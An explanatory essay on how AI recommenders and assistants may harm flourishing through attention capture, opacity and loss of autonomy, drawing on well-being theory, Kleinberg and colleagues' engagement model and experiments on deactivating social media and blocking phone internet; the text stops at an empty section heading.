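# How AI might harm human flourishing apart from job loss: attention, understanding, autonomy and manipulation

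## Human flourishing and the threats to it that do not involve jobs

Human flourishing means a life going well for the person who lives it. Much of the debate over how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect it is about who will lose their jobs and how they will then live. A smaller literature, partly philosophical and partly experimental, deals with harms that would remain if nobody lost a job, or if everyone who lost one still had a good income.

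A sixty-year-old woman with a comfortable pension, decent health and free time has no salary to lose to AI, but AI could still affect her life. An app could hold her attention for three hours when she meant to give it ten minutes. AI could leave her unable to find out why her insurer raised her premium. It could also narrow her choices, if she only books the hotels and reads the news that software shows her. Whether any of this makes her life worse depends partly on the software and partly on what makes a life good.

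### Recommenders, language models and assistants

A recommender system is software that predicts how a user will respond to items and ranks or selects what that user sees. A video app may hold many millions of clips. Its recommender typically narrows them to a manageable number of candidates, estimates how likely the user is to click on, finish or share each one, and puts the highest scorers at the top of her feed. It then logs what she does and uses the log in its next estimates. The company that runs the app decides what the scores reward. Engagement optimisation means rewarding measured use, such as clicks, time spent or return visits. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) argues that most AI systems pursue "narrow proxies" of this sort, which are at best steps towards some human benefit.

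A language model is an AI system trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word or part of a word, which lets it produce text. Its developers usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Language models underlie chatbots and many of the AI assistants that search, recommend or act on a person's behalf, for example by comparing hotels or drafting a reply to a letter. These kinds of system overlap in practice, since an assistant that names three hotels out of three hundred also works as a recommender.

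### Three theories and one evening

Philosophers tend to speak of "well-being" where others speak of flourishing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines it as what is ultimately good for a person, which differs from what is morally good or beautiful. Giving money away, for example, may be right whether or not it benefits the giver. Theories of well-being usually fall into three families, a division for which Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) cites the philosopher Derek Parfit. Hedonism identifies well-being with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, whether or not she feels anything when she gets it. Objective list theories name goods, such as knowledge or friendship, that improve a life beyond any pleasure they bring or desire they satisfy.

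The families can disagree about an ordinary evening on a recommended feed. Suppose the pensioner opens a video app at eight, meaning to watch one clip and then call her sister. She stops watching at eleven. Most of the clips amused her mildly. She never made the call, and if a friend had asked her at breakfast how she wanted to spend the evening, she would not have said watching clips.

A hedonist would judge how a woman spends her time by the pleasure it gives her. On the simplest version of hedonism, Jeremy Bentham's, only the duration and intensity of pleasure count, so three hours of watching mildly amusing clips may well be better for her than calling a difficult sister. If so, nothing went wrong. The hedonist can still find harm, but only in how she felt or would have felt, such as if she would have enjoyed the call more, or if she slept badly and was low the next day. John Stuart Mill's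 version is less favorable to watching clips, since Mill held that some pleasures are better in quality and that people who know both kinds can tell which.

Desire theorists would disagree about the same evening. On the simplest version of the theory, it went well because she got what she wanted at the time. At every swipe she wanted another clip and got one. Parfit's example of addiction shows the problem with adding up satisfied desires in this way. He imagines a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving for itself every morning, with severe suffering for anyone who goes without. Each dose satisfies a strong desire, so a life on the drug would contain more satisfaction than a life without it, yet nobody seems to have a reason to start. Many desire theorists therefore give priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, or to what a person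 wants on reflection (her considered preferences). By that standard the evening went badly, because she had wanted to spend it differently.

Even considered preferences can be misguided. In another standard case, an orphan raised in a monastery can stay or leave to work as a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no idea what those other lives are like, though he might have done better outside. Someone whose options have been filtered by software for years may be in a mild version of his position, content with the feed and unaware of what it leaves out. Some theorists reply that what counts is what a person would want if they knew all the facts. But a fully informed person may still want something trivial. John Rawls imagined a brilliant, well-informed mathematician whose overriding desire is to count blades of grass. If the pensioner, knowing everything relevant, would still choose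 the clips, a desire theorist has to say that they are good for her.

An objective list theorist can call the evening poor, whatever she felt or wanted, because it included no friendship and probably little knowledge. Some would add autonomy to the list, meaning living one's own life reflectively, and ask whether she really chose how to spend the evening. The usual objection is that such lists are elitist because they declare things good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. Hybrid theories partly accept this objection and count an item only when the person also enjoys or wants it, so the missed call is a loss only if she wanted it or would have enjoyed it.

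These verdicts can reverse when the content is different. A hedonist would judge three hours of grim and accurate war reporting to be a bad evening, while a theorist whose list of goods includes knowledge may judge it to be a fairly good one.

Many philosophers reject hedonism because of Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life without your knowing you were in it. Many people say they would refuse, which suggests that they want to do things and be a certain way, as well as have the feelings that go with it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns against dismissing hedonism after a brief look at this one case, because a hedonist can explain the refusal by saying that people who value activities for their own sake tend to get more pleasure in the end. An argument against AI is therefore stronger if it works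 on all three theories than if only an objective list theorist can accept it.

Researchers who want to measure flourishing often avoid the dispute. In *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, VanderWeele and Teubner (2026) use a twelve-item questionnaire on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security, which they consider to be valued almost everywhere. They treat the first five as ends and financial security as a means. Neither autonomy nor understanding has a separate domain, so a person could lose much of both and still get the same score, unless the loss also made them unhappy or made life feel pointless. Other schemes would capture more of this loss. For example, the psychologist Carol Ryff's scheme includes autonomy and mastery of one's environment.

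### Danaher's five threats

The pensioner's situation is close to one that the philosopher and legal scholar John Danaher thinks people should welcome. Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, argues that automating work is possible and desirable, but that automating the rest of life endangers well-being. By work he means using one's skills for an economic reward, and he objects to doing things under that condition. He gave his reasons in an interview with the physicist and podcaster Sean Carroll (2020). Work dominates people's lives and limits their freedom. Technology has made much of it more precarious and has widened the gap between good jobs and bad ones. Worry about staying employable spreads into free time (he mentions a twelve-year-old boy who took an extra class mainly because it would look good on his CV). And most workers in Gallup's surveys say they are dissatisfied.

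Danaher grants that jobs give people more than money. They also provide mastery of a skill, company, a way to contribute to society and some social standing. He argues that work need not be the only source of these things, but he is much less optimistic about life outside work, which would then have to supply them. In his account, automating technologies block human achievement. They make the world more opaque, so that people cannot follow how the systems around them work, and they lead to what he calls techno-superstition, rituals and false beliefs that give an illusion of control. They distract people and monopolise their attention. They also manipulate and dominate people, which undermines autonomy, or being the author of one's own life. Finally, they turn people into passive recipients of benefits. He illustrates where this could lead with the Pixar film *WALL-E*, in which robots do everything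 and humans ride around in motorised chairs on a diet of fast food and light entertainment.

After setting out the threats, Danaher considers two ways of living with them, merging with machines or retreating into virtual worlds, and favours the second. One reason to start from his version of the pessimists' case is that he makes it at length but rejects their conclusion.

There is a separate literature on achievement, mostly about jobs. In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) judge an achievement by how valuable the result is, how much the person contributed to it, how much effort and time it took, and how voluntary it was. When a machine does the difficult part, the result may be better than ever even though the person contributed little. They open with Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost 4–1 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later,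 saying that even as the number one player he would no longer be at the top.

In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, Danaher fears that people will become less able and less willing to act as responsible moral agents. Moral agents take ownership of what they do, while moral patients can suffer and have interests that matter but take no such ownership. People would still be agents, but they would exercise their agency less and less, first at work, then in politics and administration, and finally in private life, as AI assistants took over both deciding and motivating. Chan, in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity*, objects that Danaher assumes the last step. Danaher shows that there is a temptation to rely on assistants, but not that most people will give in to it, and the many readers who refuse Nozick's experience machine suggest that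 plenty would not. Chan concedes that people who intend to resist may yield when the moment comes. Whether most people would give in is an empirical question that neither philosopher's argument can settle.

The five threats are connected. In an October 2019 talk, available in text form from Digital Podcast, Danaher traced how one leads to another, mainly in the workplace. He argued that people who do not understand an AI system only think they control it, and that without understanding and control they cannot achieve much by working with it. The system's designers then have to direct people's attention and behaviour to keep them from spoiling its results, which reduces their autonomy. The loss of agency comes last and results from all the others. If he is roughly right, the damage to achievement and agency would begin with damage to understanding, attention and autonomy. These three are also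 easier to study now, because researchers can observe how today's feeds and assistants affect a person's evening, grasp of a subject or choice of hotel, whereas the crisis of agency is a forecast about a whole civilisation.

### What an argument about harm has to show

Anyone who claims that AI threatens flourishing in one of these ways needs three premises:

1. **Value premise.** The thing lost matters to how well a life goes.
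2. **Causal premise.** AI causes the loss.
3. **Balance premise.** What people gain from AI does not make up for it.

In *Techno-Optimism*, Danaher proposes something similar for verdicts on technology as a whole. He says a case for optimism needs a statement of the facts, a set of values, a judgement that the good prevails over the bad by those values, and a claim that technology plays a key part in making the good prevail. He adds that a pessimist can use the same template in reverse. This standard is stricter than the one a complaint about a particular harm has to meet, because the pessimist must hold that the bad prevails overall. The complaint about the app succeeds if the pensioner's life is worse than it would have been without the app, even if that life is excellent.

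In her case, the premises can fail separately. A hedonist who thinks she enjoyed her evening denies the value premise, or at least asks for evidence that she lost pleasure. The causal premise depends on what she would have done otherwise. If she would have spent the same three hours watching television, the recommender did not prevent the call to her sister. Research often lacks this comparison. Ruan and colleagues found relatively few studies that estimate how using chatbots affects mental health and flourishing. They point to one randomised trial that compared ways of using a chatbot, such as text and voice, but had no group that didn't use one.

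The balance premise gets the least attention, although a real and well-documented loss can still be worth bearing. In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter finds that Danaher and Nyholm's argument is ambiguous between a weak claim, that automation may open gaps where people used to achieve things, and a much stronger one, that it leaves fewer possibilities for achievement on balance. The second claim is stronger because automation could also open new possibilities elsewhere. The feed's harms must likewise be weighed against its benefits, since it may have taught the pensioner to prune her roses on another night.

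Weighing gains against losses also requires distinguishing two kinds of value. *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (Zimmerman and Bradley, 2025) defines something as intrinsically valuable if it is valuable "in itself" or "for its own sake". Something has instrumental value if it is useful for getting something else, as money is. VanderWeele and Teubner think that many of AI's likely benefits are instrumental, while many of its threats concern what is intrinsically good in a human life. An assistant finds train times faster or cleans up some code, but people who hand over too much could lose their own reasoning, creative effort and relationships, which VanderWeele and Teubner regard as parts of flourishing and not just ways to achieve it.

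The observation is useful, but it does not prove the balance premise. It assumes an objective list of goods. A hedonist values reasoning and autonomy only as means to pleasure, and on that view much of the lopsidedness disappears. Intrinsic goods also do not automatically outweigh instrumental ones. Robot-assisted surgery, one of VanderWeele and Teubner's examples of a beneficial use, is only a means, yet the years it adds to someone's life may be full of friendship. The value of an instrumental gain depends on what it leads to. If an assistant saves the pensioner an hour a day, the hour counts fully as a benefit when she spends it with her sister, but very little of it does when she spends it on a feed she would rather not be watching.

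## What attention is and how a system can capture it

An evening on a feed takes attention as well as time. The pensioner can knit while she listens to a concert, but she can't follow a clip and a conversation with her sister at once. Theorists disagree about why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Attention*, some think the brain can process only so much of what reaches the senses, and others think a person can consciously follow only so many trains of thought. A third group doesn't appeal to limited capacity, and points out that anyone who acts coherently has to settle on something to act on. They all treat attention as selective. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a person attends to something when her mind selects it in order to respond to it, for example by reaching for it or memorizing it.

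Selecting something to attend to takes a moment, but reading a long letter also requires sustaining attention, which means staying on the same target while other things compete for attention. The psychologist William James described this as the faculty of "voluntarily bringing back a wandering attention, over and over again". An app can therefore interfere by drawing attention to itself or by making itself harder to leave.

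People only partly control their attention. In an experiment that Neville Moray published in 1959, people heard a different stream of words in each ear and repeated one stream aloud. Their own name in the other ear could still catch their attention. People also tend to look for a target that once came with a large reward, and attention can become a habit. This may be why people still glance at a silent phone on a table.

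The idea that attention is scarce in an economic sense goes back to a 1971 essay by Herbert Simon. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes the passage, in which Simon describes his neighbours' pet rabbits, which had bred. A world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce. Similarly, information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Hapgood's *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (2018) notes Simon's further point that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient. If ten thousand people each spend two minutes on a newsletter, they spend over 330 hours together, however little it cost to send.

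Simon thought that designers of information systems were wrong to keep supplying more information to people who needed help filtering most of it out. Recommenders do that filtering, so his argument is a reason to want them, and any complaint against them has to be about what they select for.

### Williams's three lights

Saying that apps "steal" attention treats it as a stock of something, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science considers a metaphor. Attention may use up a limited resource, as a car uses petrol, without being that resource. In *The Citizen is the Product*, a chapter of *Stand out of our Light* (2018), James Williams avoids this problem by asking what people give up when they pay attention. His answer is everything they could have attended to instead. For example, a parent who watches one more episode of a series may miss a talk with an anxious child.

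On this view, a person can lose much more than a few minutes, so Williams broadens the notion of attention. His "spotlight" is attention in the ordinary sense, directed at the task in hand. The pensioner loses it when she picks up her phone to find her sister's number and watches a clip instead. The "starlight" is the capacity to act on longer-term goals and values. She wants to be someone who keeps in touch, and no single evening prevents that, but after a year of such evenings the sisters have barely spoken. The "daylight" is the set of capacities, such as reflection and reasoning, that people use to define their goals and values. If she lost those, she might stop asking whether keeping in touch mattered to her.

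Williams gives an example from his own life of losing starlight. Social media had trained him to value "likes" for their own sake, so he spent more and more time thinking up clever posts. He calls this pettiness, by which he means pursuing a low-level goal as though it were a higher one. Williams thinks people who lose starlight can still notice that they are off course and correct it, but without daylight they would have trouble knowing what the course was.

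Williams offers the three lights as a heuristic and makes no scientific claim for them. They help to keep different harms apart, but they use "attention" more broadly than psychologists do. Psychologists who study attention don't measure reason or intelligence, and Williams says he is stretching the concept towards the will. So evidence about one light doesn't carry over to the others. For example, evidence that notifications make people slower at a task doesn't show that notifications erode anybody's values.

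### What counts as capture

Psychologists call it capture when something takes a person's attention involuntarily, even for a second. Most people are glad when a smoke alarm does this, so an argument about flourishing needs a narrower definition of attention capture: getting and holding someone's attention in ways that go against their considered preferences.

Interest doesn't meet that condition. A birdwatcher looks at every movement in a hedge, and she wants to. Absorption describes how deep attention goes, whether or not the person wants it, so a surgeon and a compulsive gambler can both be absorbed for six hours. Persuasion changes what someone believes or wants. A poster can do that in four seconds, while a feed can hold someone's attention for an evening without changing her opinions. Addiction involves more than capture. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge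 of Understanding What Users Want*, point out that formal models of addiction include how past consumption changes the body, and therefore the value of consuming or abstaining later. An app can capture someone's attention for a whole evening the first time she opens it, before any such change.

A gripping novel is a harder case. A reader means to sleep at eleven but reads until two. If she still thinks at breakfast that it was worth it, the book only absorbed her. If she had firmly wanted the sleep and still thinks she should have had it, the definition implies that the novel captured her attention that night. This sounds odd, but accepting it seems better than making an exception for books. A novel is likely to do this less often than a feed, because it ends and because its author wrote the same chapters for everyone, without knowing where this reader would be tempted to stop.

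Whether a system captures someone's attention depends on the person as well as the design, although some designs make capture much more likely. A tourist who sets aside twenty pounds and half an hour for a slot machine, enjoys herself and leaves has done what she wanted. The man beside her had the same plan but is still playing at midnight. The machine has captured his attention but not hers, even though the lights and odds are the same.

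On this definition, a feed that its user endorses does not capture her attention, however cleverly engineers designed it. Suppose a nurse watches dance videos for forty minutes after every late shift, has thought about the habit and would keep it. An objective list theorist may think she could spend the time better, but that is a different complaint. The case is harder if the feed itself led her to endorse the habit. A system that changes what its users want can also change what they want on reflection, and then their considered preferences are no longer an independent check on it. The definition therefore works only if users' capacity to reflect on and decide what they want, which Williams calls daylight, is more or less intact.

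An app that blocks other apps does the opposite of capturing attention. Suppose a pensioner sets one at breakfast to close her video app after ten minutes of use. When it does so that evening, she is very annoyed. The blocker frustrates her more obviously than the video feed does, but it overrides only a passing wish and serves the one she had on reflection. If her daughter had installed it without asking, she could fairly object, but her objection would be about who decides how she spends her evening rather than about capture.

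### How engagement optimisation works

A company can end up capturing attention without anyone there intending it. In more detail, a recommender's cycle of predicting, ranking and logging goes roughly like this:

1. The app logs what each user does: which clips it showed her and in what order, how long she watched, what she liked, shared or skipped, and when she left.
2. Engineers use these logs to train a model that predicts how she will respond to clips she hasn't seen, based on features of the clip, her history and the behaviour of similar users. The model might give a 30% chance that she finishes a clip and an expected watch time of fifty seconds.
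3. A formula combines the predictions into one score per clip, with a weight for each kind of response.
4. The app ranks the clips by score, shows her the highest first and observes what she does with them.
5. The engineers, or an automatic process they have set up, retrain the model on the new data, and the cycle starts again.

Companies also run A/B tests, in which they show two versions of an app to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results. If they are measuring time spent, they choose the version that people use for longer.

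Suppose clips that withhold their ending keep people watching. The system will predict longer watch times for these clips and rank them higher, whether or not any engineer has noticed why. Nobody has to ask the pensioner if she is glad she watched, and the log records her three hours of viewing but not the phone call she would otherwise have made.

The process assumes that what people do reveals what they want, which economists call revealed preference. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform that relies on this assumption to a party host who sees a guest eat nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have welcomed a refill. Behaviour misleads the host because people sometimes choose mindlessly, and because they give too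 much weight to the present, so the guest keeps taking one more chip despite never having wanted to eat thirty.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform only wants to make its users happy, and still find that it can make them worse off. A charity that wrote a browser plug-in to reorder people's feeds for their own good could do the same. If it had only their clicks and viewing times to go on, it would have to favour whatever engaged them most.

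### A model of a user in two minds

To work out when engagement is a misleading measure of what users want, Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as two decision-makers, an impulsive system 1 that reacts only to the current item and a system 2 that looks ahead and considers the whole visit. They treat system 2's preferences as what the user actually wants, so these correspond to considered preferences.

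The user goes through a stream of items, such as videos or posts, whose average value to system 2 is *v*. For each item she gives up *W*, the value of what she could be doing elsewhere. After each item, she still has a use for more with probability *q*. Otherwise, further items are worth nothing to her. Kleinberg and colleagues call *q* the content's span. They call *p*, the probability that an item appeals to system 1, the content's moreishness. When an item does appeal to system 1, she goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop.

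A visit then has two phases. Until she has had enough, she gains *v* − *W* per item on average, and this phase lasts for an average of 1/(1 − *q*) items. After that she would like to leave, but she can do so only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. This takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each of them costs her *W*. Adding the phases together gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

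expected net utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app. If the net utility would be negative, the user stays away, and her utility and engagement are both zero. The platform can measure engagement by session length, but it can't measure utility.

Some invented numbers show what can go wrong. Let *W* be 1 and *v* be 3 throughout.

| Content | Span (*q*) | Moreishness (*p*) | Items per session | Net utility |
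|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Greater span | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Greater moreishness | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
| Greater moreishness still | 0.8 | 10/11 | 15 | 0 |

Raising either the span from 0.8 to 0.9 or the moreishness to 5/6 doubles the session length, but the first change doubles what she gets out of the session and the second halves it. A company that looks only at session length would consider both changes equally successful. If it keeps raising moreishness, sessions lengthen until they reach fifteen items, when the visit has no net value to her. If moreishness rises further, she stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly go "cold turkey" and delete their accounts.

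Moreishness isn't always bad, because what appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable on reflection. Suppose that *v* rises steadily from 3 to 4 as *p* goes from 0 to 1, with the span still at 0.8. Her utility then rises from 10 to a peak of about 11.5, at a moreishness of roughly 0.55. A company that maximised session length would instead choose a moreishness of about 0.94, where sessions run to nearly twenty items and her utility has fallen to zero.

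Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content on offer can be worse for the user than a less engaging alternative for only two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may have a greater span and a lower value, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. They also prove that maximising engagement is nearly optimal for the user if none of the content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. They compare such content to salad and the moreish kind to junk food.

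These results are about a model and don't establish how moreish any existing app is. The model predicts long sessions for a good Italian course as well as for a bad habit, so high engagement can equally come from content that people value. The model also assumes that users correctly estimate, before they open an app, what a visit will be worth to them. Under this generous assumption, a user stays away whenever a visit would leave her worse off on average, so the app never makes her life worse than it would be without it, only worse than a better app would make it. The pensioner, who expects to watch one clip, doesn't fit this assumption. If people regularly underestimate how long they will stay, they can lose on balance and still keep coming back, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

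A platform could find out which kind of content it has by asking users how much time they want to spend. In the model, that time covers only the first phase, so if a user wanted five items and watched ten, the surplus of five implies a moreishness of 5/6. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising this surplus, because someone who never opens the app has no surplus. They suggest using surveys to judge how far to trust engagement, partly because surveys produce far less data than logs do.

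### Ranking two videos

A company could also include people's later judgements in the score itself. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an app can offer the pensioner a compilation of kitchen disasters or a lesson on pruning roses. For each video, the app predicts how many minutes she would watch. It also predicts how glad she would say she was to have watched it, from 0 to 10, if asked the next morning.

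| Video | Minutes | Rating | Score by watch time | Minutes + 2 × rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen disasters | 12 | 3 | 12 | 18 |
| Pruning roses | 7 | 8 | 7 | 23 |

Including the ratings moves the roses ahead of the disasters, which lead on watch time alone. That order depends on the weight of 2, which counts each rating point as two minutes of viewing. With a weight of 1 the videos would tie at 15, and with a lower weight the disasters would lead again. The company has to choose the weight, because data about the pensioner can't determine it. If the company sells advertising by the minute, it loses five minutes of viewing each time the roses come first. Most users never answer a survey, so the app would also have to guess their ratings from those of users who do, and those users may not be typical.

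The choice of score would often make no difference. If the pensioner were likely to watch the pruning lesson for fifteen minutes, it would rank first under either score, and she would spend that time on something she valued.

But including ratings doesn't remove the bias towards length. Suppose a third video shows her the same cut in two minutes, and she would rate it 9. It scores 2 + 18 = 20, less than the seven-minute lesson, even though she would be gladder to have watched the shorter one. As long as minutes add to the score, the app will tend to favour teachers who take longer to explain the same thing.

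## Does attention capture make lives worse?

A feed can hold people longer than they want and still do them little harm. An argument that attention capture makes lives worse needs four premises, two of which divide up the causal premise set out earlier:

1. **Value premise.** Control over one's own attention is a large part of a good life, or a condition for one.
2. **Capture premise.** Systems that optimise engagement take people's attention in ways that go against their considered preferences.
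3. **Loss premise.** This displaces activities that people value, or weakens their ability to attend.
4. **Balance premise.** The benefits of these systems do not make up for the loss.

If all four conditions are true of someone, attention capture has made her life worse. They can be true of some users and not others.

### Control over one's attention

William James called the ability to bring back a wandering attention "the very root of judgment, character, and will". The pensioner must be able to keep her mind on her sister's letter for a few minutes to work out why her sister sounds hurt, and playing chess or comforting a child takes the same ability. An objective list theorist may add that directing one's own attention is good in itself, as part of autonomy.

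Many good moments involve no such control, though. A walker stops because she hears a nightingale. Parents of a newborn can't choose what to attend to for months, and many are glad of the experience. A defender of the value premise can reply that a person has control if, over weeks and years, her attention mostly goes where she would want it to go on reflection, even if she doesn't choose every target. The walker and these parents meet that standard, since they are glad of what took their attention. A harder case for the premise is someone with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) whose mind wanders all day and who lives very well. Such cases suggest that a modest amount of control is enough for a good life, in which case a small loss of it may not matter much.

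For a hedonist, control over attention matters only because some pleasures, such as reading a long novel, take concentration. This weaker reading of the premise is compatible with all three theories of well-being. But if control matters only for what it makes possible, showing that a feed held the pensioner's attention against her wishes doesn't yet show that she lost anything. Only a desire theorist who counts considered preferences can infer a loss from that alone.

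### Do people use feeds more than they want to?

Economists test for self-control problems by offering people a way to restrict themselves. Someone who is happy with how much she uses an app has little reason to accept. In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let some of about 2,000 American Android users set daily time limits on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, with no reward for doing so (*Digital Addiction*, 2022). Over twelve weeks, these participants used the apps about 22 minutes a day less than those who could not set limits. The economists also paid some people to cut down for three weeks. They used the apps nearly an hour a day less during those weeks and about 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks afterwards, which suggests that habit drives part of the use. The economists fitted a model to these results and estimated that self-control problems caused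 31% of use.

The participants also slightly underestimated how much they would use the apps later, so Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption of accurate foresight looks a little too generous. Most people still seem to have known roughly how much they would scroll, although people can foresee a habit and give in to it anyway.

All this is good evidence that people use their phones more than they want to. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the economists didn't compare a ranked feed with an unranked one. They also included web browsers, which people use for many things besides feeds, and left out TikTok.

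Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did make that comparison, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They recruited 806 Twitter (now X) users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had picked and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then showed participants both sets, mixed in random order, and asked of each tweet whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

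Overall, participants valued the tweets picked by engagement ranking slightly more than those in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). This suggests that the ranking does not generally go against what people want. But participants valued the political tweets it picked less than the political tweets in the chronological set, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranking also selected tweets that were angrier, more partisan and more hostile to the other side, and its selections left readers feeling worse about their political opponents.

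Milli and colleagues conclude that the ranking does not cater to users' stated preferences. They point out that it made people spend more time on the platform in Twitter's own experiments, while participants in their study liked the tweets it chose hardly any better. That gap between time spent and liking is real, but the result for tweets as a whole gives the capture premise little support, because people did not like the ranked tweets any less.

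The survey question may also miss regret about time spent on a feed, because participants rated each item separately. The pensioner could truthfully say of every clip that she would like to see more like it, and still wish she had stopped at ten past eight. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they answered questions about every tweet, including some they would normally have scrolled past.

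In a further analysis, the researchers re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by what that person had said about them. The new selection contained less anger and hostility, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed that follows considered preferences may therefore be more pleasant to read but teach people less about those who disagree with them, which makes it less clearly an improvement if knowledge is part of a good life.

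### Apps that people use but wish away

People may also use an app while wishing it did not exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everybody else stayed on. The average answer was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. Economists would usually take these sums as the apps' value to their users.

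The researchers then asked about deactivating other students' accounts as well as the participant's own. This time, the average user was willing to pay $28 to have this done on TikTok and $10 on Instagram. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a collective trap. Suppose a student's friends make their evening plans and share jokes on TikTok. She might prefer that none of them used it, but if she leaves alone, she misses all of that. So she stays, which gives her friends one more reason to stay.

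The student isn't weak-willed, and because her friends are on TikTok, she may want to use it even on reflection. Her case therefore need not involve attention capture as defined earlier. A blocking app would help the pensioner keep to her ten minutes, but it would leave the student worse off, because she needs her friends to stop too. Products without a clever algorithm, such as an expensive brand of trainers, can create the same kind of trap. The dollar figures are students' guesses about a month off the app, which most of them had never tried, and being left out hurts a good deal at their age.

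### What people gain by disconnecting

In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (2025), Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues tested whether people benefit from going without mobile internet. They recruited 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada who agreed to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online on a computer. About half had the block first, while the others served as a comparison group for two weeks and then started their own block.

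The researchers measured sustained attention with a five-minute test. Participants had to press a key whenever they saw a city, which happened nine times out of ten, and hold back when they saw a mountain. They also answered questionnaires about their mood, life satisfaction and mental health.

| Measure | Blocked first: before | After two weeks | Waiting group: before | After two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
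| Phone use (minutes a day) | 314 | 161 | 336 | 322 |
| Well-being (seven-point scale) | 4.65 | 5.05 | 4.45 | 4.54 |
| Attention test (accuracy score) | 2.75 | 2.91 | 2.85 | 2.81 |

The waiting group improved by similar amounts when it got the block. During the first two weeks, the researchers texted participants to ask how they felt at that moment. Those with the block averaged 6.6 out of 10, and the others averaged 6.0. Castelo and colleagues compare the gain in attention to being ten years younger. They also found a larger effect on depression than antidepressants typically have, though they warn that their participants differ from patients in clinical trials.

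The experiment supports the idea that phones displace activities people value. With the block on, participants spent more time in the "offline world", a category that covers meeting people, exercising, being in nature, hobbies and reading books. They also slept slightly longer and felt more in control of themselves. Statistically, these changes accounted for part of the gain in well-being but none of the gain in attention, which remains unexplained.

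Most participants did not keep to the agreed block. Only 266 of the 467 ever set it up, and 119, about a quarter, kept it on for at least ten of the fourteen days. The main analysis includes people who gave up, so the results don't come only from the most determined. But a third of participants did not complete all the surveys, and those who did had better mental health and attention at the outset. The low compliance may show that people struggle to resist their phones, but it may equally show that they need them for maps, train tickets and banking.

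Expectation may also have affected the results. Participants knew the study was about smartphones and well-being, and 83% were keen to use their phones less. People who hope to feel better without the internet may report feeling better. Expectation is less likely to explain the gain on the attention test, which was also smaller.

The main limitation for an argument about AI is that the experiment blocked the whole mobile internet. The block removed recommended feeds, but it also removed work email, shopping and news alerts. People could concentrate better simply because they stopped getting work email in the evening, so the results can't show how much of the benefit came from losing AI-ranked content.

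Experiments on single platforms address that question more directly and find much smaller effects. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day and raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, describes a larger experiment with about 35,000 people before the 2020 election. Six weeks off Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and six weeks off Instagram by 0.04. An improvement of 0.06 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

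Castelo and colleagues say that blocking Facebook has about a fifth of the effect they found. The ratio is only rough, because they divided the average change by how much individual changes varied, whereas the Facebook researchers divided by how much people differ from one another. Still, the gap is too large for that difference in calculation to explain all of it. Substitution probably explains some of the rest, since a person who gives up Facebook can open YouTube instead. In the 2018 experiment, people spent some of the hour they gained watching television by themselves.

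Cutting down on smartphone use may do more good than giving it up entirely. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* (2024) describes an experiment in Germany in which some people gave up their smartphones for a week, others cut their use by an hour a day, and the rest carried on as usual. Both groups that reduced their use became more satisfied and less depressed and anxious, but four months later the benefits were stronger among those who had only cut down. This would make sense if phones do people some good up to a point. The study relied on participants' own estimates of how long they used their phones.

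None of these experiments changed only the ranking and then measured well-being. Guess and colleagues (2023), whose work Milli and colleagues discuss, tested the effects of Facebook's and Instagram's rankings for up to three months. They found no significant change in how hostile people felt towards political opponents, but they were not measuring well-being. The most useful test of the capture argument would randomly give people the same app with either an engagement-based ranking or one built on their considered preferences, then ask how their lives were going.

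### Is the ability to concentrate declining?

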